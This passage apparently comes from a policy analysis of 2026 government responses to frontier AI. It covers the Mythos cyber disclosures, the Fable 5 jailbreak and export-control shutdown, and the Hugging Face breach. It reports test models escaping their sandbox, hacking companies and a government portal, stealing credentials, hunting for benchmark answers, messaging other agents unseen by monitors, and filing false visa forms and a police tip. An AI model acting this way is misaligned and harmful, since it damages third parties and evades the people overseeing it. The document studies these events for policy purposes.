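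A refrigerator filled with a different gas still keeps food cold, but a laboratory that gave up automated research would make slower progress. The leading AI companies also have no more profitable product that a ban would help them sell. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for coalitions of "the green and the greedy", meaning environmentalists and the companies that stand to gain from a rule. In AI, the companies most likely to gain from a limit are those that have fallen behind, and they have less influence than DuPont had.

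The legal and diplomatic methods are easier to apply to AI. A legislature could let an agency act on a danger it can reasonably anticipate, as Congress did in 1977, and a treaty could begin with modest limits and fixed dates for reviewing them. Both would need reliable figures like the ones CFC producers had been reporting through their trade association for years. Those figures gave the negotiators a 1986 baseline for measuring the cuts.

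## Claude Mythos in 2026: a government reacts to a capability

In April 2026 Anthropic itself disclosed that its new model could break into widely used software. The heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve met the chiefs of the largest American banks about it the same day. In June the government restricted two successor models, although nobody had shown that they had done any harm. The restrictions forced Anthropic to take both models offline worldwide.

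### The announcement of 7 April

The model was called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three that developers had already repaired:

- One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine from a distance.
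- Another was 16 years old and sat in FFmpeg, a common video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing anything wrong.
- In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to find and exploit security flaws. *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, explains that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Engineers with no security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Developers had so far fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found.

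DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, so it failed about half as many tasks. It also turned 72.4% of the flaws it identified into working attacks, which earlier Claude models had consistently failed to do.

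Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone less careful had a similar model, which it expected would be soon. The announcement was a capability demonstration that included some capability metrics.

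### The bank meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to a meeting at the Treasury in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) names the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among them. The two officials wanted to be sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems.

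The speed is a little less remarkable than it looks, because many of the executives were already in town for an industry meeting. Anthropic had also been discussing the model with American officials before it told the public, and many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks. Officials may have reacted within hours of the announcement, but nobody has published the date they first heard of the model, so we don't know how long they actually took to respond.

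The meeting also didn't restrain anyone. Officials asked possible victims to defend themselves, which ranks no higher than an inquiry on the ladder of restraint. Anthropic, the model's maker, set the first limit on 7 April, when it announced as its own decision that it would hold back the public release. On 10 April Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". He may have been taking credit for a decision the company had made without government pressure.

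Other countries' central banks responded almost as quickly. The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders on 10 April, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

### The plan to vet models like drugs

The Trump administration had come to office opposed to AI regulation. On his first day, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers to share safety test results. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had demanded the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never applied to an American business, and the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

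Mythos complicated this policy because agencies now wanted the model for their own defence. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reports that the White House was looking for ways around its own ban. Anthropic says it worked with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies for about ten weeks up to the end of June.

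By early May the White House was considering whether to formally vet all new AI models before release. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plan, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them. In Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), Hassett suggested a stronger process, in which companies would release such models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so a similar system for AI would have placed the strictest kind of binding duty on companies.

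That idea did not survive the month. The White House planned to have Trump sign an executive order on 21 May, with technology executives around him, but he called it off a few hours beforehand. The draft leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The two texts are almost identical:

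| Provision | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a developer gives a model to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who decides which models count | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Same |
| Basis for that decision | Classified tests of cyber capability | Same |
| Mandatory licensing | Expressly not authorised | Same |
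| Time allowed to write the framework | 60 days | 60 days |

The government therefore lost up to 60 days with each new model because of the late lobbying. The drug-style licence was already missing from the draft, so the lobbying did not remove it.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, telephoned the president to object to the executive order, arguing that reviews would slow American companies in their race with China and that a voluntary process might one day become compulsory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump before he cancelled the signing. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that Musk and Meta both said those conversations came afterwards. It also reports that technology companies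 had pushed for a window of just 14 days.

But the industry was divided. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for voluntary vetting. Semafor attributes the objectors' success to allies in the vice president's office and on the National Economic Council, which Hassett led. Trump's own explanation was that the United States was ahead of China and he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".

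Most of the signed order concerns defence. It directs agencies to protect their networks and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two analysts at CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the rest of the order will probably change little, because most of the large developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

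The order requires officials to decide how capable a model must be in cyber tests to count as a "covered frontier model", so the trigger threshold is based on measured capability. But the tests are classified, and a developer whose model crosses the threshold has no obligation to do anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer could therefore decline to take part.

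### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both new models were built on the same underlying system. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with possible cyberattacks. A person close to Anthropic said the company had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and had received approval to release it, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

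Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed as partly chance. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials urged him to tell Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the two spoke that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

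The next day, a Friday, officials told Anthropic to take the models down. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company, but a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1pm, gave the company 90 minutes and would not explain the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21pm, and by about 10pm Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer.

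Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It did not order a shutdown. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the document, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

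The worldwide effect followed from a rule about "deemed exports". Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The letter therefore applied to a Canadian customer in Chicago and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. To block all foreigners, it had to shut off access for everyone.

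The directive imposed a binding duty that halted use of the two models. It did not forbid Anthropic to develop others, though foreign staff lost access to the models they were working on.

### Export law applied to a chatbot

The government has not published the letter, but several lawyers and reporters have described its legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department inform a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, which officials call an "is informed" letter, takes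 effect at once, without public consultation.

The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Applying one to Fable 5 was new in at least three ways:

- It treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had covered the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy.
- It treated remote use as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had said that using software over the internet, without receiving the technology or its code, was not an export.
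- It covered every foreigner in the world, though the provision about military intelligence names particular countries.

Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests many legislators thought it lacked that power. Rozenshtein, a law professor, still found the legal framework plausible on its face in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the government withdrew the controls at the end of the month.

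On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability, and whether it had tested them all against one standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, partly answered them at a hearing in July. He said that the department had not consulted other agencies and did not need to for the type of letter it had issued. In testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said the Commerce Department's AI testing centre does such assessments.

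### What kind of trigger it was

A capability demonstration triggered the directive, but unusually, Amazon gave the demonstration to officials in private. Strictly speaking, Amazon had demonstrated a weak safeguard. Anthropic had already publicly described the underlying model's capabilities in April, and the jailbreak suggested that the public might be able to access them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it knew of no such bypass that had led to a harmful result.

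One report, if true, would change this classification. According to Fortune (2026), Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Using it to break into somebody's systems would have been an incident. The government has not confirmed the suspicion, and Kessler's testimony concerned the risk of the model spreading and did not mention an attack.

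Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the company repeated the exercise on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

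Anthropic had a large financial interest in this argument, because it had applied to sell shares to the public and the controls threatened its best products. But its comparison with other models is easy to check, and the government has published nothing that contradicts it. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the original and improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Judging by the public evidence, the firmest restraint in the American AI cases resulted from a weak demonstration.

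Amazon's report also reached officials who were already inclined to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post story that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The agency's trust in Anthropic had fallen after the company added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits these events well, since the NSA had a solution ready and Amazon's report supplied a recognised problem.

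Still, the directive contradicts the hypothesis that governments impose binding duties and halts on AI only after damaging incidents. It is a narrow counterexample because it involved one company, relied on a contested use of an old law, and ended quickly.

### How the shutdown ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. Over the next two weeks it trained a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

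On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was back the next day. Only Fable 5 was shut down worldwide for the full 18 days, since some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after two weeks.

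As the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for government testing. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, so an agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown.

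| Date in 2026 | Measure | Degree of restraint | Days after the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Officials warn the banks | Inquiry at most | 0 |
| 2 June | Order on early access to models | Voluntary commitment | 56 |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for two models | Binding duty in form, halt in effect | 66 |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn after Anthropic makes new promises | Voluntary commitment | 84 |

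### The unpublished testing framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to write the framework for testing new models. In mid-October it was still not public. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and says outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

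The order expressly says that it authorises no licensing requirement, so on paper the charge is wrong. The argument for it rests on what officials did and said after the signing. In June an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's announcement of the end of the controls, in which he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". When a congressman asked at the July hearing what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the department had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in the order.

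Other developers seem to have understood that the government might want a say in their releases too. According to Mayer Brown, one announced on 26 June, at the government's request, that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. OpenAI's model also went through government reviews, which the company called unsustainable, according to Axios.

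A developer that skips the framework breaks no law, and a court might well strike down another letter like Lutnick's. But few companies would risk losing their best product for weeks while a court decided, so for developers of the most capable models, the voluntary commitment probably works much like a binding duty. It lacks the published standards and regular procedure that make the FAA's powers predictable to aircraft manufacturers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for a review agency created by statute for this reason. In response to the fear that companies would capture such an agency, Rasser points out that in June the government set policy based on one company's unverified claim about another's product. Anthropic also says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process fixed in law.

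The breaches disclosed from July onwards cannot explain the framework's origin, because the order had already settled its subject, voluntary character and deadline on 2 June. The breaches may have changed the details or helped to delay the text past August, but outsiders could not check either possibility while the framework stayed secret.

### Why this demonstration moved officials

AI models' scores on cybersecurity tests had been public before April, and no Treasury Secretary had summoned the banks because of them. The CyberGym result alone would probably not have changed that, because an official can't tell from a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% what might break. Anthropic's announcement named operating systems and browsers that every government department and bank relies on. The developers of some of that software had confirmed the flaws by fixing them, so an official could understand the danger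 without trusting a benchmark or a forecast.

The possible victims were also a definite group, and a powerful ministry was responsible for them. Regulators consider every bank at the April meeting important to the stability of the whole financial system, and Bessent stayed in charge of the response until June. The June order gave the Treasury the clearinghouse for software flaws, which puzzled people who expected the government's cybersecurity agencies to run it. The Canadian and British reactions support this explanation, because central banks in both countries had no quarrel with Anthropic and still took up the same danger within days. None of Anthropic's published examples involved a particular bank, so the banks mattered more because of who was responsible for them than because of anything the model had done.

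Anthropic's decision to hold back its product probably made the warning more believable, since companies often exaggerate what their products can do but seldom give up sales to do so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos's abilities, according to Axios, without causing a second alarm on the same scale. But officials were already working on the problem by then, so this is only weak evidence that withholding mattered. Withholding also cannot explain the harsher measure in June, which followed a public release that Anthropic refused to reverse.

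National security is the better explanation for the June directive. The letter based the directive on the risk from foreign military intelligence, and the NSA had wanted controls for some time. Treating the matter as a security issue also gave officials a legal power they could use the same afternoon, without Congress or public consultation. As at Three Mile Island, the government acted fastest by using a power it already had.

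Many observers suspected a simpler motive, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that this speculation arose because nobody had explained why the government singled out the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged it by celebrating the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But that motive does not fit the quick settlement, the staged release that the government asked of another developer, or the April response, when some participants took Powell's presence at the bank meeting as a sign that the concern was financial stability.

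The dispute more plausibly affected how much benefit of the doubt officials gave Anthropic. The FAA had given Boeing far more in 2018, despite projecting 15 fatal crashes. In 2026 officials had a disputed report about a few software flaws. They dismissed Anthropic's assurance that other models could do the same and acted within about a day. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access to fix the problem.

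## The Hugging Face breach and the disclosures that followed

On 21 July 2026, three weeks after the US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. This was an actual incident, in which the models entered a company's servers and took data. Over the next five months it led to inquiries and promises, but to nothing as strict as the licence requirement of 12 June. If governments restrain AI mainly after damage, the breach should have led to more restraint than the Mythos announcement or the Fable 5 jailbreak had.

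### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack computer systems. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The models were supposed to work without internet access, but they gained it, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers, and searched for them there. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model, about the size of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release.

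According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging system. They also took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used other people's accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further.

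Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools and stopped it. It published an account on 16 July and reported the matter to law enforcement, without yet knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its investigators connected the alert to the breach on 20 July, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet, which it shouldn't have been able to do, and leaving messages for other agents. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff closed some of the security holes and let the tests resume, but the leaders handling the problem did not know about the messages. The monitoring system that OpenAI was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging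 Face, but these tests had no such monitoring. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, somebody had noticed the problem, but the people who could have acted on it never got a clear warning.

### Other companies search their records

OpenAI's announcement led other developers to check their own tests, and more cases came out over the next eleven weeks:

| Made public | Whose model | What happened |
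|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models broke into three organisations' systems |
| 4 August | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it |
| 5 August | Meta | A model hacked another company |
| September | Anthropic | The company found a fourth break-in, from January |
| 18 September | Google | A Gemini model had hacked three companies in May |
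| 24 September | OpenAI | An agent had entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Agents had used public data on US government websites in unexpected ways |
| 9 October | Anthropic | A test model had filed 20 visa applications with the State Department, and a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder |

Several of these cases preceded the Hugging Face breach, but nobody recognised them at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company found its first three by searching old records after OpenAI's announcement. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* adds that the victims had not noticed either. Anthropic found these three break-ins in about 141,000 test transcripts, or roughly one in every 47,000. At that rate, a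 million such tests would result in about 21 break-ins. The true rate may be higher, because Anthropic later admitted that the search had missed a set of transcripts, including the one that recorded the fourth case.

There were fewer separate failures than the table suggests. Ortutay reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that the security startup Irregular was running the tests in which Google's and Meta's models hacked other companies. Irregular said that Meta's case involved the same test-environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

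The US government websites are a doubtful case. OpenAI's agents had read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and OpenAI found no sign that they had compromised anything. But the same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

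The largest figure in the affair came on 26 September, when Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The figure counts cases under investigation, not confirmed break-ins. OpenAI's review in July had distinguished three kinds of activity: the compromise of a whole platform, which it had found only at Hugging Face; the use of a few individual accounts; and the ordinary use of public websites. A count that mixes these three is a poor measure of how much harm AI systems are doing, though it does suggest that the companies had not been watching closely.

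### What governments did

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Degree of restraint | Days after 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI | Inquiry | 13 |
| 20 August | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | Inquiry | 30 |
| Early September | California opens an investigation | Inquiry | About 45 |
| 24 September | Australia's prime minister criticises OpenAI | None | 65 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | 70 |
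| 30 September | California subpoenas OpenAI | Inquiry | 71 |
| 9 October | White House officials demand incident reports | Mandatory in name | 80 |
| Mid-October | Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas | Inquiry | About 85 |
| 3 December | Companies agree deadlines for the accord | Voluntary commitment | 135 |

The state attorneys general acted first. In their letter, they told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach and suggested that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. In the survey *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey, a lecturer at Berkeley's law school, writes that California's investigation widened from the Hugging Face breach to multiple "incidents". Dempsey thinks much of the activity that autumn may have little effect, but some of it could be consequential. A company must obey a subpoena, but it can keep training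 and releasing models while it hands over the documents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had started its inquiry in the summer. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law.

In Australia, the agent had entered a portal that held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the intrusion after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By then 98 days had passed, and Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it.

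### The White House Accord

The first federal step beyond an inquiry came on 29 September, when the heads of several technology companies had lunch with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed an AI accord. Amazon and Microsoft are not listed as signatories. According to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. They also promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that closely matches the summer's events.

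The accord has four layers of control. A company sets technical limits on its models, an internal team monitors their safety, an outside auditor checks the results, and an independent board committee reviews whether the company is keeping its promises. Trump compared the agreement to a constitution and called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, more accurately described it as a continuation of self-regulation.

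The accord had no dates until 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, published three days later, gives the timetable:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, choose an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for building technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls, and try to convene the board committee |

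The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, a weakness similar to the FAA's reliance on Boeing's own staff. An outside auditor is more independent than an employee, but still depends on the company for access and probably for the next contract.

The promises may be slightly stronger than the word "voluntary" suggests. The FTC has long treated a company's broken public promises, such as violations of its own privacy policy, as a form of deception. It could in principle do the same to a company that announced an auditor and never hired one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the December dates, so he has a say both in what the companies promise and in whether anyone punishes them for breaking those promises. He might hesitate, though, to discredit an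 agreement he helped to run.

### A reporting duty without a penalty

The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, used much stronger language on 9 October. Anthropic had just told the government about the visa applications, 19 from August and one from May. The State Department said it had processed none of them and nobody had hacked its systems. The task force's leaders nevertheless said that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional".

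Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, treat the statement as a break with the administration's voluntary approach, but note that officials did not explain how they would enforce it or what the penalties would be. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls it a rare effort to exert more power over the companies. Officials had issued no regulation and cited only the companies' agreement with the president and the companies' duty to national security. On the ladder of restraint, this is a voluntary commitment that the government described as a binding duty. Companies may still obey it because they remember how quickly the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June.

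The 20 rejected web forms provoked harsher words than the break-in at Hugging Face, most likely because the victim this time was the federal government. The Mythos announcement had moved officials for a related reason. The Treasury was responsible for the banks that might be attacked, while no department is responsible for Hugging Face.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of building a system for companies' reports. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

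### What the companies did on their own

The only halts after the breach were voluntary ones by the companies. OpenAI locked away the research model that had led the attack and delayed some of its largest training runs. According to Axios, on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. On 26 August OpenAI said its largest planned run was still on hold.

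A wider pause followed in September. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It announced the pause on 26 September. On 28 September it also postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

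Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after its July disclosure, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused some training.

A government order with the same effect would count as a halt. But OpenAI decided when its September pause began and ended, and 11 days is short for a company that takes months to develop a model. Governments may also have influenced the pauses. By mid-August, 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep its records, which gave it a strong reason to look careful. It also had good technical reasons to pause, since its models had just taken over part of its own network.

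OpenAI also adopted a rule similar to a trigger threshold. When a monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November the company could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. No American law requires OpenAI to keep the rule or the ability to cut off output that quickly.

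### Why governments did not go further

Nobody died, and Hugging Face was running normally within days, which must have made a mild response easier. But the limited harm can't fully explain that response, because American regulators have acted firmly after other incidents that did little harm. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 787 nine days after a battery fire on an empty aircraft, and regulators kept several reactors shut after Three Mile Island, which did almost no measurable harm to health. Those agencies already had the legal power to act, whereas no American agency can order a company to stop training or testing a model. The June export letter was not a precedent for such an order, because it restricted foreigners' access to two finished products, and OpenAI was not offering its research model to anyone.

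Hugging Face did not call for restraints on AI after the breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI and took the breach as proof that AI safety needs openness and "broad access to AI for every defender". His staff had a practical reason to agree, because the safeguards on leading commercial models had blocked their attempts to analyse the attack. The safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights. Hugging Face had less reason to seek restraints than Sweden had to demand a treaty after Chernobyl, because it is an AI company whose business depends on people sharing models.

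In May, Trump had called off the signing of an executive order because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, and on the day of the accord he repeated his support for building data centres quickly. Even his angry statement of 9 October ended with a promise that America would lead the world in AI. His officials disagreed among themselves, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the new task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

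The elections of 3 November gave the Trump administration reasons both to act on AI and to avoid burdening the industry. A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. But people who run or invest in AI companies had made some of the biggest personal donations that MAGA Inc., a campaign group aligned with the president, received in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave it $25 million. A voluntary accord signed five weeks before the vote let Trump appear with the industry's leaders and talk about safety without placing a burden on any of them.

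Congress also had little time to pass a law. Its members spend much of August and October of an election year campaigning, and bills that have not passed by early January lapse when the new Congress begins. This helps explain why there was no federal law by December, but not why agencies wrote no rules.

Europe did not act more firmly, even though the EU already has a general law on AI. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the breach was never going to reach the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a lawyer could argue that a test which spills onto another company's servers counts as real-world testing. However, legislators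 wrote the real-world exception with planned trials in mind. The law is strongest once people can buy a model, but nearly all the incidents of 2026 happened during development and testing.

### Loss of control or bad security

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" for the world and said it showed that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Critics with ties to the industry, quoted by Ortutay, blamed many of the summer's events on poor security at the companies that build the technology. The disagreement matters for policy because a government that blames careless testing will ask for better security, while one that sees a loss of control may want to limit how capable models become.

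The critics have a good deal of evidence. OpenAI ran the tests without many of its customer safeguards to measure the most its models could do. When it later repeated the work with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the company's July cases to a misconfigured test environment run by an outside firm. The testers had also told those models that the exercise was fictional and that they should break into another machine, so a model that attacked a real one may have been following its instructions as it understood them. Gemini guessed the password of one of the three victims in Google's cases and found the passwords of the other two in public.

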